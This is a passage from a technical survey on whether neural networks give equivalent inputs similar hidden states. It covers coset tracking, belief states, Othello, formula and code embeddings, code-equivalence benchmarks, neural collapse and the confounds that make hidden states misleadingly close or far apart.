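A network that tracks this second set of cosets tracks object 3 and ignores the other two. It can update the position of object 3 at every step, just as it can update parity. But you can also combine parity across blocks of steps, since two odd blocks always make an even one. You can't combine positions this way. Suppose you know only that one block takes an object from last place to the middle and that the next takes an object from last place to first. You still don't know where object 3 ends up, because it enters the second block in the middle.

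Subgroups whose cosets combine in this way are called normal. The associative algorithm works by combining blocks, so we would expect transformers that use something like it to settle on normal subgroups. In Zhang and Li's survey of standard transformers, every set of cosets recovered came from a normal subgroup, while recurrent networks passed through cosets of both normal and non-normal subgroups during training. However, a transformer that received feedback from its last layer tracked the cosets of a non-normal subgroup for a time, so this isn't a strict limit on transformers.

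The recurrent networks that learned the even rearrangements of five objects went through such a stage, in which they tracked the places of two objects but not the other three. There are 20 ways to place two objects, and in four of the six networks, the average hidden states for these 20 placements lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. When Zhang and Li copied only the three dimensions containing the dodecahedron from one sequence to another, 90 to 99.9% of the predictions over the next 50 steps followed the copied placement. Individual hidden states varied around their averages, so histories in the same coset had similar but not identical vectors.

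The transformers' hidden states reflected the partial answers. Zhang and Li tested groups with classes of 4, 8 and 12 states. Linear probes on the last layer identified the class with over 99.9% accuracy, but identified the right member of the class only 24.9%, 12.6% and 8.2% of the time, which is about chance. In the group with classes of eight, the spread within a class was 0.0024 of the distance between classes. These transformers placed equivalent histories close together, but placed many non-equivalent histories with them. The linear probes can't rule out that the hidden states encode finer information nonlinearly. In another group, a linear probe failed to detect a property that was the product of two linearly detectable ones.

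The order of the steps also made little difference to these transformers. When Zhang and Li shuffled the steps before a given position, beyond the short range that a model tracked exactly, its predictions changed by an average of 0.001 to 0.016 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that ignores order can't distinguish FB, which gives 231, from BF, which gives 312. As with swapped sums, the test needs reorderings that change the result as controls for reorderings that don't.

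Zhang and Li built pairs of both types for a task with three running numbers, x, y and z, which start at 0. The token a adds 1 to x. The token b adds 1 to y and adds the current value of x to z. Each token has an inverse that subtracts instead. The order of the tokens affects only z, which is 2 after aab, 1 after aba and 0 after baa.

Each pair of histories with the same final state was made by inserting a token followed by its inverse into a random sequence, and the inverse followed by the token into a copy. The insertion cancels out either way, so the histories match in length, token counts and final state. Other pairs had the same token counts, even when odd and even positions were counted separately, but different values of z. For example, aaaabbbb gives a z of 16 and bbbbaaaa gives 0. Three four-layer transformers, trained with a higher learning rate on these four tokens, got both answers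 right in 96.9% of the pairs with different values of z, so they must have been using more than token counts.

The two sets of pairs would also be well suited to comparing hidden states, since neither length nor token counts could explain a difference between the sets. The experimenter would have to match the sets on how their histories end, because the cancelling tokens can sit well before the end of the sequence, and a long shared ending would make hidden states more similar for reasons other than equivalence.

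### Do the same continuations remain possible?

Comparing a model's outputs avoids having to choose a layer, a position and a measure of distance. The compression test of Vafa and colleagues checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01. The distinction test uses pairs of histories that lead to different states, and finds the shortest continuations that are possible after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model separates correctly, and precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that are correct.

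For the taxi models, a state is the current intersection together with the destination:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with random changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly, but it treats equivalent histories differently half the time. This resembles the finding that recurrent networks reliably separate automaton states but often keep several clusters for each state.

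The compression test is strict. No continuation truly separates two histories that lead to the same state, so a pair scores 0 if the model's predictions separate the histories on any continuation, and 1 otherwise. A pair fails if one token in a continuation has a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other, so two histories could have very similar hidden states and still fail.

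Other results suggest that the failures are not just an effect of the threshold. When Vafa and colleagues replaced the shortest-path model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest at 10% of turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes when they replaced 75% of its turns. They also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it looked much less like Manhattan than a map made from true routes with the same rate of random errors.

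The pattern was similar in other tasks. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3, logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. A Qwen model had the highest score, 0.53. In Othello, a transformer trained on synthetic games did well on both tests. One trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board.

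If a transformer fails the compression test by giving different outputs after two equivalent histories, its last-layer vectors must also differ at some point in the continuation, because it computes its outputs from them. Passing the test doesn't show that the hidden states match, since a transformer could produce the same outputs from different hidden states by attending to earlier tokens.

### When the history leaves the state uncertain

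So far, each history has led to a definite state, but often a history only makes some states more likely than others. The probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the states are called a belief state. Two histories with the same belief state are equivalent for prediction, because any given future sequence has the same probability after either history.

Shai, Riechers and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, so that its output looks like 01R01R. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can work out these beliefs:

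| History | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The histories 100 and 110 are equivalent. The histories 10 and 101 give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for the bit after that, which is always 0 following 101 but is 1 three quarters of the time following 10. An optimal predictor has to distinguish these two histories even though its next prediction is the same for both.

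Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next token would arrange its hidden states according to belief states. If so, histories that lead to the same belief state should produce matching hidden states, at least in the directions that represent beliefs. They tested this on a source with three hidden states and three tokens, which they chose because its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. After they trained a four-layer transformer on the source's output, a linear regression from the 64 numbers in each last-layer hidden state to the three probabilities in the belief state reproduced the fractal.

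The fractal became sharper during training. In a control, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point. The regression then mapped every hidden state to the centre of the triangle, which shows that the regression can't produce the pattern from arbitrary labels.

This is strong evidence that a linear map can recover the beliefs, but weaker evidence that histories with the same beliefs have nearby hidden states. The regression ignores any direction that doesn't help predict the beliefs, and those histories could be far apart in such directions. The source is also awkward for a paired test. It has infinitely many belief states, so exact matches may be rare. Recent tokens also affect its beliefs more than earlier ones, so histories with similar beliefs will often end in the same tokens. The repeating source would be easier to use because many of its histories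 soon lead to exactly the same belief.

The choice of layer matters too. In other experiments, Shai and colleagues found that the last layer did not represent the belief states well and that the information was spread over earlier layers. They suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. In the repeating source, the histories 10 and 101 could then have the same hidden state in the last layer even if their states differ in earlier layers.

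Belief states also complicate the taxi results. One model trained on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly changed. The route so far therefore gives evidence about which streets became longer, so even an ideal predictor might expect different continuations after two routes to the same intersection. Championship Othello raises the same issue, because an opening may reveal something about the players. Some of the low compression scores may therefore reflect real information in the history rather than a failure to track the state.

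### Othello positions and the order of moves

In board games, many different histories can lead to the same position. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained eight-layer transformers on mixtures of Othello variants. One variant, Iago, has the same rules as ordinary Othello but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares, so every ordinary game has an Iago counterpart with the same sequence of boards.

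Chawla and colleagues fitted linear probes to read the board in a model trained on both games, then compared the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity between the two games was about 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After they applied the best rotation in each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for rotated random directions.

They also fitted a single rotation to the hidden states from pairs of twin games. They then gave the model an ordinary game, rotated the model's hidden states at one layer, and let the remaining layers run. When they did this at any layer except the last, the model predicted the legal moves of the Iago twin almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its score was −2.9, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing.

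Comparing raw distances could easily miss this correspondence, because hidden states can represent the same board along different directions. But the twin games also contain the same moves in the same order, so the rotation could be matching a record of the moves as well as the board. The correspondence therefore doesn't show that different move orders lead to the same hidden state.

The compression test comes closer because it uses different openings that reach the same board, but it compares only the predicted moves. A direct test would compare the hidden states after two such openings. Othello also provides unusually good control pairs, because the order of moves affects which discs flip. The same moves in a different order can fill the same squares but leave different colours on them. If the experimenter also keeps the last move the same, the equivalent pairs and the control pairs match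 in length, tokens and ending, and differ only in whether the two boards in each pair are the same.

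## Do embeddings of formulas and programs follow function or form?

Formulas and programs also allow closely matched pairs. Experimenters can change what one computes by editing a single symbol, or rewrite it completely without changing what it computes. They can usually check the result by algebra or by running the program. Many of these studies compare embeddings, single vectors that represent a whole formula or program. An embedding may be the output of a network built to produce one, or the average of a language model's hidden states over all the tokens.

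### Training networks to group equivalent formulas

The work on formulas described here is older, dating from 2017 to 2023, and used networks built for the purpose, not general language models. It is still useful because it shows the difference between finding that a network gives equivalent inputs close vectors and training it to do so.

Allamanis, Chanthirasegaran and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Continuous Semantic Representations of Symbolic Expressions*, trained a network to give equivalent expressions nearby vectors. They generated logical and polynomial expressions, simplified each to a standard form, and grouped those with the same standard form into equivalence classes. Their "equivalence network" reads an expression as a tree. For a + c·(a + c), it combines the vectors for a and c into a vector for a + c, combines that with the vector for c, and continues until it has one vector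 for the whole expression.

The network was trained to identify the class of each expression, which draws the vectors of expressions in the same class together. In early experiments, the vectors still mostly reflected syntax. Allamanis and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which trains a small network to compress and then reconstruct the vectors of a subexpression and its parts. They hoped that compression would discard syntax before meaning. Without this objective, nearest-neighbour performance on new classes fell by about 20%.

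The score is the share of an expression's nearest neighbours that are equivalent to it:

score_k(q) = |N_k(q) ∩ c| / min(k, |c|)

Here q is an expression, c is its equivalence class, and N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. If four of the five nearest neighbours of an expression from a large class are equivalent to it, its score is 0.8. The table gives average scores for k = 5, as percentages, on classes that were entirely absent from training:

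| Expressions | Token counts | Recurrent network | Two-layer tree network | Equivalence network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with + and − | 25.9 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 99.3 |
| Polynomials that also use multiplication | 13.9 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 86.2 |
| Logical expressions with five operators | 10.7 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 58.1 |
| Very short polynomials | 37.8 | 34.1 | 59.1 | 55.3 |

These scores have demanding controls because Allamanis and colleagues generated every expression up to a given size, so each formula is compared with near copies that mean something else. The recurrent network's nearest neighbour for a + c·(a + c) was b + c·(a + c), which differs by one letter and isn't equivalent. A network can only score 99% if it places formulas closer to their equivalents than to near copies like this one.

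So a network can learn a notion of equivalence that extends to new classes. But this network was given equivalence classes and trained to place their members close together. Such training doesn't guarantee closeness, as the low scores of the other networks in the table show. The addition networks weren't trained to place 1+3 near 3+1, so closeness there would reveal something about how they represent sums.

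### Carrying out operations on formula vectors

Lee, Szegedy and colleagues studied rewriting, a common step in computer-checked proofs, in *Mathematical Reasoning in Latent Space* (2019). For example, the theorem x² = x·x rewrites the formula 3² = z as 3·3 = z. The theorem x + y = y + x leaves 3² = z unchanged because the formula contains no sum, and Lee and colleagues count this as a failure.

They trained one network to predict, from the vectors of a formula and a theorem, whether the rewrite would succeed. Another network predicted the vector of the rewritten formula, so it served as an action map that also took the theorem as input. To carry out several rewrites, they used each predicted vector as the next starting point, and a third network translated between the vector spaces of the other two. They never gave the networks the intermediate formulas.

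After up to four steps, they gave the final predicted vector to the success-predicting network and used AUROC to measure how well it ranked the theorems that could rewrite the true formula above those that couldn't. Performance fell with each step, but after four steps it was still well above two baselines: using the vector of a random formula, and ranking theorems by how often they work on any formula. The networks had trained only on single rewrites of the original theorems.

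This result depends on form at least as much as function. The formulas 3² = z and 3·3 = z are equivalent, but x² = x·x can rewrite only the first, so their vectors must differ for the network to predict the next rewrite correctly. A network that gave all equivalent formulas the same vector would pass a test of whether paired states are close together, but it would fail this test of predicting rewrites.

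Valentino, Meadows and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Operational Mathematical Derivations in Latent Space*, extended the approach to six operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, differentiation and integration. They compared two ways of predicting the vector of a result, e_y, from the vector of the starting expression, e_x:

projection: e_y ≈ W·[t, e_x]

translation: e_y ≈ T·e_x − t

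Here t is a vector and T a diagonal matrix, both specific to the operation, and W is a learned matrix shared by all operations. Under projection, operations therefore differ only in the constant vector they add. Translation also lets each operation rescale the coordinates of e_x separately, which may be why it was better at telling operations apart.

In the same-expression test, the network had to rank four correct results above 20 wrong ones, which came from applying the other five operations to the same starting expression. In the same-operation test, the 20 wrong results came from applying the same operation to other expressions. With a transformer encoder, translation raised mean average precision (100% if every correct result ranks above every wrong one) from 71.5% to 86.6% on the same-expression test. On the same-operation test, projection scored 92.2% and translation 90.9%.

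A network can easily pass the same-operation test without applying the operation. In the networks trained with projection, the starting expression's own vector was already much closer to the correct results than to the wrong ones, with a difference in average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.88. This is expected, since adding z to u + cos(log(−z + o)), for example, leaves most of the formula in place. In the same-expression test, the difference was necessarily 0, because each result counts as correct for one operation and wrong for the other five.

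The networks could also chain operations. After six steps, the best one picked the correct expression out of five candidates up to 50% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the vector for addition doesn't specify which variable to add. The network has to predict one vector that is close to all the possible sums, so training rewards it for placing expressions that aren't equivalent close together.

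### Programs that steer a robot

Jin and Rinard's experiment with robot programs is closer to the main question because they trained their model only to predict text. Each training example contained five pairs of grids, showing the robot's world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The text never showed the grid between two instructions. They used probes to read three properties of that intermediate state from the model's hidden states as it wrote a program: which way the robot faced, how far it had moved from its starting position, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Jin and Rinard call the geometric mean of the three accuracies the "semantic content".

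Training went through three phases. In the first half, the model's programs were often repetitive and only about 10% were correct. In the third quarter, they became much more varied, but the share of correct programs rose only to 25%. It then climbed to 92.4% in the last quarter. Semantic content was lowest in the middle phase and then rose. Over the second half of training, it was strongly correlated with the share of correct programs (R² of 0.82 to 0.90, depending on the probe).

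Semantic content was sometimes high in the first phase too, but only because the programs did so little. At one point, the model answered every problem with nine instructions to pick up a marker, so the robot never moved and a probe had almost nothing to learn. This showed up in the altered-semantics control, which trains new probes after reassigning the meanings of the instructions. In the first phase, probes did equally well when left and right were swapped. Later, they did better with the true meanings than with the swapped ones, and the difference grew as the model wrote more correct programs.

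The growth of this gap is useful evidence because it follows the model's accuracy. The true meanings might be easier for a probe to compute than the altered ones, but that alone wouldn't explain the pattern. The programs also became more varied for part of this time, which could have contributed to the growth.

The control gives a different picture for past and future states. Jin and Rinard also trained probes to read the robot's situation two instructions earlier and two instructions later. The table shows the results for their most capable probe, which has two hidden layers:

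| Situation | True meanings | All movement and marker instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Two instructions earlier | 85.4% | 83.1% |
| Now | 82.3% | 76.1% |
| Two instructions later | 77.3% | 65.6% |

For past states, the probe did almost as well under the reassigned meanings. This suggests that the hidden states contain a usable record of recent instructions as well as some information about the robot's actual situation. Jin and Rinard take the scores for later states as a sign that the model encodes what it is about to do. The evidence for that is weaker, because a baseline that is given the current situation and predicts no change scores 75.6% two instructions ahead.

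These are all probe results, so they don't show how close the hidden states of equivalent programs are. The task would suit a test of this, though, because two left turns and two right turns both reverse the robot, while a left turn and a right turn leave its direction unchanged. Both programs in a pair would need the same target grids, since a model with a different goal has to write different instructions next, even from the same situation.

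Some embeddings even separate equal states on purpose. Ghanem and Finkbeiner (2026), in *The Shape of a Program*, trained networks to reconstruct programs from traces, the sequences of states that programs pass through. In two-dimensional plots of robot-program traces from their main network, each state's nearest neighbours were other states on the same trace. But the network's input included a vector for each state's place in the sequence, added so that a robot that turns right and then left, ending in its original state, does not return to the same point. Closeness in the plots therefore mainly reflects the order of events.

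### Renamed and translated code

Code gives experimenters all four combinations of similar or different text and the same or a different function. Take this Python expression, which adds up the positive numbers in a list of integers:

`sum(x for x in xs if x > 0)`

For the list 3, −1, 2 it returns 5. Other programs can be compared with it as follows:

| | Same function | Different function |
|---|---|---|
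| Similar text | `sum(x for x in xs if x >= 0)` returns 5 | `sum(x for x in xs if x < 0)` returns −1 |
| Different text | a loop that adds `max(x, 0)` to a running total returns 5 | `len(set(xs))` returns 3 |

Replacing `>` with `>=` doesn't change the output, because adding zeros doesn't affect a sum, but replacing it with `<` changes the function completely. If embeddings follow function, the loop should be closer to the original than the version with `<`. If they follow form, the version with `<` should be closer. The other two cells can't be used to distinguish between the hypotheses.

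Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, used the same four categories. They found that existing datasets consist mainly of equivalent pairs and contain few near copies with a different function. They had a language model write all four kinds of variant for each program, ran tests to check function, and measured similarity of form with CodeBLEU, which compares tokens, syntax trees and data flow. The embedding models they tested had trouble recognising which pairs had the same function. Training on the new pairs improved performance, but as with the equivalence networks, this shows only that a model can learn the distinction when given labels.

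Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, studied hidden states in two language models that they had not trained to group equivalent code. They looked for "concept layers", which would represent what code does regardless of how it is written. They replaced the variable names in each function with random strings and kept only the functions that still passed their tests. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens and measured the cosine similarity between the original and renamed versions at every layer. They did the same for solutions to one problem in different programming languages.

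Similarity was at or near its highest in the middle layers, from 8 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 31 to 43 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Yin and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each token's grammatical role, such as being part of a loop or a function definition, and these did worst around layer 9 in the Llama model and layer 36 in the Qwen model. Yin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers abstract away from syntax and represent the logic of the code.

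However, the similarity curves include only equivalent pairs. If all code looks more alike in the middle layers, the curves would peak there whether or not those layers represent function. This is plausible because Holmström and colleagues found high similarity between random pairs in language models. Renamed functions also keep their keywords, operators and structure, so their similarity could reflect shared form. The syntax probes don't rule out these explanations, because a layer can lose grammatical detail without gaining information about function. A control curve for edits that change what the code does, such as `>` to `<`, would show whether the peak is specific to equivalent code.

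A later experiment in the same work does include non-equivalent pairs. Yin and colleagues classified two programs as equivalent if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeded a threshold chosen on separate data. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, peaked at 0.823 in layer 9 of the Llama model and at about 0.86 in layer 38 of the Qwen model. When they asked the models directly whether the programs were equivalent, the scores were 0.684 for Llama and 0.768 for Qwen.

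This is better evidence that the middle layers help to separate equivalent from non-equivalent code. But if half the pairs were equivalent, calling every pair equivalent would already give an F1 score of 0.67. The difficulty of the task also depends on which non-equivalent pairs are used. Programs that solve unrelated problems differ in constants, structure and vocabulary, so an embedding could separate them without representing what either one computes.

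Code embeddings that keep more information about form may capture function less well. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well embeddings from 14 models revealed a program's type of algorithm and its author, whose style shows in naming, formatting and structure. Models that preserved more of this style tended to generalise less well across programs with the same function. Models with similar retrieval scores could also respond very differently to the same function-preserving edit, so a good retrieval score doesn't show that an embedding ignores form.

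### Asking models whether two programs are equivalent

Other researchers give a language model two programs and ask whether they are equivalent. The model reads both in one prompt and can compare them line by line, so a correct answer doesn't require the two programs to have similar hidden states. But these benchmarks include non-equivalent pairs as controls, which the similarity curves lack.

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, built a benchmark from seven kinds of edit, each with a harmless and a harmful version. For instance, the harmless version of one edit negates the condition of an "if" statement and swaps its two branches. The harmful version negates the condition but leaves the branches where they are. Each pair received between one and five edits, and Oza and colleagues ran tests to confirm their effect. The table shows how often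 three models gave the right answer:

| Pair before editing | Edits | Right answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one program | harmless | equivalent | 98.0% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| Two copies of one program | harmful | not equivalent | 30.5% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Two different solutions to one problem | harmless | equivalent | 76.9% | 71.8% | 54.8% |
| Two different solutions to one problem | harmful | not equivalent | 39.7% | 77.4% | 92.6% |

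The Qwen model usually accepted near copies as equivalent, even after harmful edits. GPT-5.1 caught 93% of the harmful edits to near copies but recognised only 55% of the equivalent pairs that began as different solutions. Both patterns are consistent with relying partly on form, since the Qwen model erred when the texts were similar and GPT-5.1 erred when they were dissimilar.

GPT-5.1's errors may have another cause. The benchmark counts two correct solutions to a contest problem as equivalent, but its prompts omit the problem description. Two solutions can agree on every input the contest allows and differ on others, such as negative numbers. A model that considers all possible inputs could answer "not equivalent" and be right by the strict definition.

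Some harmful edits were also easy to spot, such as renaming a variable in some places but not in others. When Oza and colleagues removed renaming from the benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 75.5% on near copies with harmful edits and from 77.4% to 65.5% on different solutions with harmful edits.

In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. Equivalent pairs had two correct solutions, and non-equivalent pairs had one correct and one incorrect. The prompts included the problem description. Mistral-7B would have looked like the best model in the study on equivalent pairs alone, because it accepted essentially all of them as equivalent, but it also accepted at least 97% of the non-equivalent pairs.

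OpenAI's o4-mini was the best of the nine models overall. It was right on 80 to 85% of equivalent pairs and 83 to 93% of non-equivalent ones, and did about as well across programming languages as within one. It did worse on harder problems. From the easiest problems to the hardest, the share of equivalent pairs it accepted as equivalent fell from 83.0% to 54.2%, while the share of non-equivalent pairs it accepted rose from 5.5% to 33.3%.

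Sun and colleagues also examined 81 pairs that o4-mini repeatedly got wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the right answer on 19 of them, and all three models failed on 24. Many of the failures are therefore specific to a particular model.

Sun and colleagues fitted a statistical model to o4-mini's answers to separate the influence of function from that of form. Whether the programs were really equivalent had by far the largest effect on the answers. Similarity of form, measured by CodeBLEU, had a smaller effect. Even after the researchers accounted for true equivalence, difficulty, programming language and length, o4-mini was more likely to answer "equivalent" when the two programs had more similar code, whether or not that answer was correct.

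## What can make two hidden states close, or far apart, for the wrong reason?

Similar code made o4-mini more likely to judge two programs equivalent, whether or not they were. Two hidden states can similarly be close even though the network hasn't represented what the inputs do, and they can also be far apart when it has.

### Shared words and positions

Patel, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *On Neurons Invariant to Sentence Structural Changes in Neural Machine Translation*, compared the activations that sentences and their paraphrases produce in a transformer that translates English into German. In 1,169 pairs, they turned an active sentence into a passive one ("She took the book" and "The book was taken by her"). In another 114, they turned a clause into a noun phrase, such as "before she arrived" into "before her arrival". The part of the network that reads the English has six layers with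 1,024 units each. They averaged each unit's activation over the words of a sentence, then measured how well these averages correlated between the originals and the paraphrases.

They found strong correlations, but they could produce similar ones without any paraphrases:

| Inputs compared | What they share | Correlations between units |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and its paraphrase | meaning, most words, similar length | some strong |
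| A sentence and random words | length, and therefore positions | some strong |
| A sentence with and without position information | words | some strong |
| Two unrelated active sentences | grammatical form | −0.17 to 0.20 |
| A sentence and random words without position information | nothing | −0.27 to 0.31 |

Position affects how close two hidden states are because this network adds to each word's vector a fixed vector for its position, and later layers carry the sum forward. The passive sentences were only about two tokens longer than the active ones, so most of their positions matched.

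Patel and colleagues conclude that word choice and sentence length explain most of the similarity. Their controls show that shared words or positions are enough to produce strong correlations, but they don't rule out a contribution from meaning. Testing for one would take pairs with the same words but different meanings, such as their example of "Rose likes Josh" and "Josh likes Rose". The network encoded the difference between active and passive voice. When they shifted the activations for passive sentences toward the average for active ones, the German translations became more active.

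Averaging over words can make this problem worse, as it does for swapped sums, because it removes word order. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) suggests that averaging brings out the meaning paraphrases share, but the two sentences about Rose and Josh differ only in word order.

Later work added distractors, which share a sentence's wording but not its meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor at every layer of several language models. A layer succeeds only if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Shared wording caused errors at every layer, though fewer in later ones. Models trained to place similar meanings close together were almost perfect when the distractor named a different entity,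 but did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

Rizwan and colleagues also found that wording caused the most errors in the middle layers, where a linear probe was least accurate at identifying the tokens. This is evidence that a layer can lose detail about form without representing meaning any better, which is the objection to Yin and colleagues' "concept layers".

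The same bias appears with single words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that, in models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2-13B, activations overlapped more for one word with two meanings than for two words with the same meaning. But *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrased questions were closer together than distractors that shared more of their wording. The difference in wording was modest, with an average overlap score of 0.61 for the distractors and 0.51 for the paraphrases.

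Distractors with high word overlap control for shared wording but not for shared answers. Two paraphrases of a question have the same answer, while a distractor usually has a different one, so the paraphrases' hidden states may be close because of the answer rather than the operation.

### Shared answers

A network that chooses from a fixed list of answers has a reason to give every input with the same answer the same final vector. Its last layer turns the vector h into one score per answer, Wh + b. Training minimises cross-entropy (CE), which is high when the correct answer gets a low probability. It usually also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that indirectly keeps h short. Suppose that W and b are fixed and that h can move freely. The best h for an input then minimises

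L(h) = CE(Wh + b, y) + (λ/2)·‖h‖²

where y is the correct answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The input appears in this formula only through y. The function is also strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, so all inputs with the same y have the same best h. The sums 1+3 and 0+4 should therefore end up with the same vector modulo 5. Nothing in the argument requires the answers to follow a rule.

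*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves a stronger result for a model in which W and b can also change. If every answer has equally many examples and h has enough dimensions, then at the optimum the vectors for each answer coincide, and the vectors for different answers lie as far apart as possible, at equal angles. This is called neural collapse. With K answers, the cosine similarity between the vectors for two different answers is −1/(K−1), or −0.25 for addition modulo 5. Real networks can't move each vector freely, but *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that in a three-layer network, the vectors for each answer nearly coincide once the training error and its gradient are small.

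A network that only memorises its answers shows the same pattern. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* describes an experiment that randomly labelled every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Large enough networks fitted all the labels even though there was no rule to learn, and their final vectors collapsed into one cluster per label. The clusters may be looser when only some labels are wrong, since *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) found that memorising noisy labels weakens the collapse.

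Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* that language models' hidden states also collapse together within a subspace, meaning along certain directions, when the same set of next tokens follows their contexts. "3+5=" and "2+6=" could therefore be close in those directions just because 8 follows both.

Control pairs with the same answer reveal this kind of closeness. In a fully collapsed layer, 1+3 is exactly as close to 0+4 as to 3+1, so the AUROC for swapped pairs against same-answer pairs is 0.5. But the AUROC would also be 0.5 if the network had used commutativity in an earlier layer and then kept only the answer. So the experimenter also has to test earlier layers, where there is some evidence that the collapse is weaker.

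Inputs held out of training help to rule out a lookup table, because the theory of collapse describes only the training examples. They don't rule out the possibility that two states are close because they share an answer, since a network that generalises well may place new sums near old ones with the same answer. Matching outputs may also reflect only the shared answer. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a network with perfect test accuracy gives a+b and b+a the same answer even if it is a lookup table.

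### Everything close together

If a network maps every input to nearly the same point, equivalent pairs are close, but so are all other pairs. This can happen early in training, when the networks that Kvinge and colleagues studied predicted the same answer for every input. It differs from neural collapse, which keeps the hidden states for different answers apart.

A ratio exposes the problem:

R = (average squared distance between equivalent states) / (average squared distance between inequivalent states)

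A value near 0 means that equivalent states are relatively close, and a value near 1 means that the network doesn't separate them from the rest. If every hidden state moves toward a single point until all distances are a thousandth of what they were, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink equally and R stays the same. Research on neural collapse uses a similar measure:

NC₁ = (1/K) · trace( Σ_W Σ_B† )

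Here Σ_W describes how the vectors vary around the average for their answer, and Σ_B describes how those averages vary. The symbol † marks a pseudo-inverse, which takes the place of division.

Averages can hide a partial collapse. Suppose a network trained on addition modulo 5 separates all the answers except 3 and 4, which it gives the same vector. There are ten pairs of different answers, so if the other nine are equally far apart, the denominator falls by only a tenth. Partial collapse occurred in the coset-tracking transformers that Zhang and Li studied, which separated classes of states but not the states within a class. Reporting R for every pair of answers, or the distance from each state to its nearest inequivalent one, is therefore better than reporting an average. Even then, inequivalent states may be far apart for an irrelevant reason, such as a difference in their last symbol.

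### Equivalent states that look different

The opposite error happens when the hidden state also holds something unrelated to the operation that varies much more. Suppose that a network judges parity from strings written in digits or in words. Its hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 3 for digits and −3 for words, and the second is 1 for even and −1 for odd. The output layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 2:

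| Input | Hidden state | Output score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | (3, 1) | 2 | even |
| one one | (−3, 1) | 2 | even |
| 10 | (3, −1) | −2 | odd |
| one zero | (−3, −1) | −2 | odd |

The output layer gives the same output for "11" and "one one", but their hidden states are 6 apart and have a cosine similarity of −0.8. The states for "11" and "10" are only 2 apart and have a similarity of 0.8, even though their answers differ. A proximity test on these pairs would suggest that the network does not use parity, because format accounts for 90% of the variance. Centring the states changes nothing because their average is already zero. Scaling makes the two pairs equally close, so the test still does not detect parity.

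The solution is a control pair that also differs in format. "11" and "one zero" are 6.3 apart, with a similarity of −1, so "11" is closer to its equivalent than to this control. But you can only match the format if you know it matters, and in a real network, noise could easily hide the difference between 6 and 6.3.

Another option is to measure only the differences that affect the output, with ‖W(h − h′)‖. This distance is 0 for "11" and "one one" and 4 for "11" and "10". In a layer with 512 units and five possible answers, at most five independent directions affect the output, so two states can differ along at least 507 others without changing the answer. However, with this measure, two states can again be close only because they share an answer. It also misses differences between states that give the same answer now but should lead to different answers later.

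### Networks favour simple features

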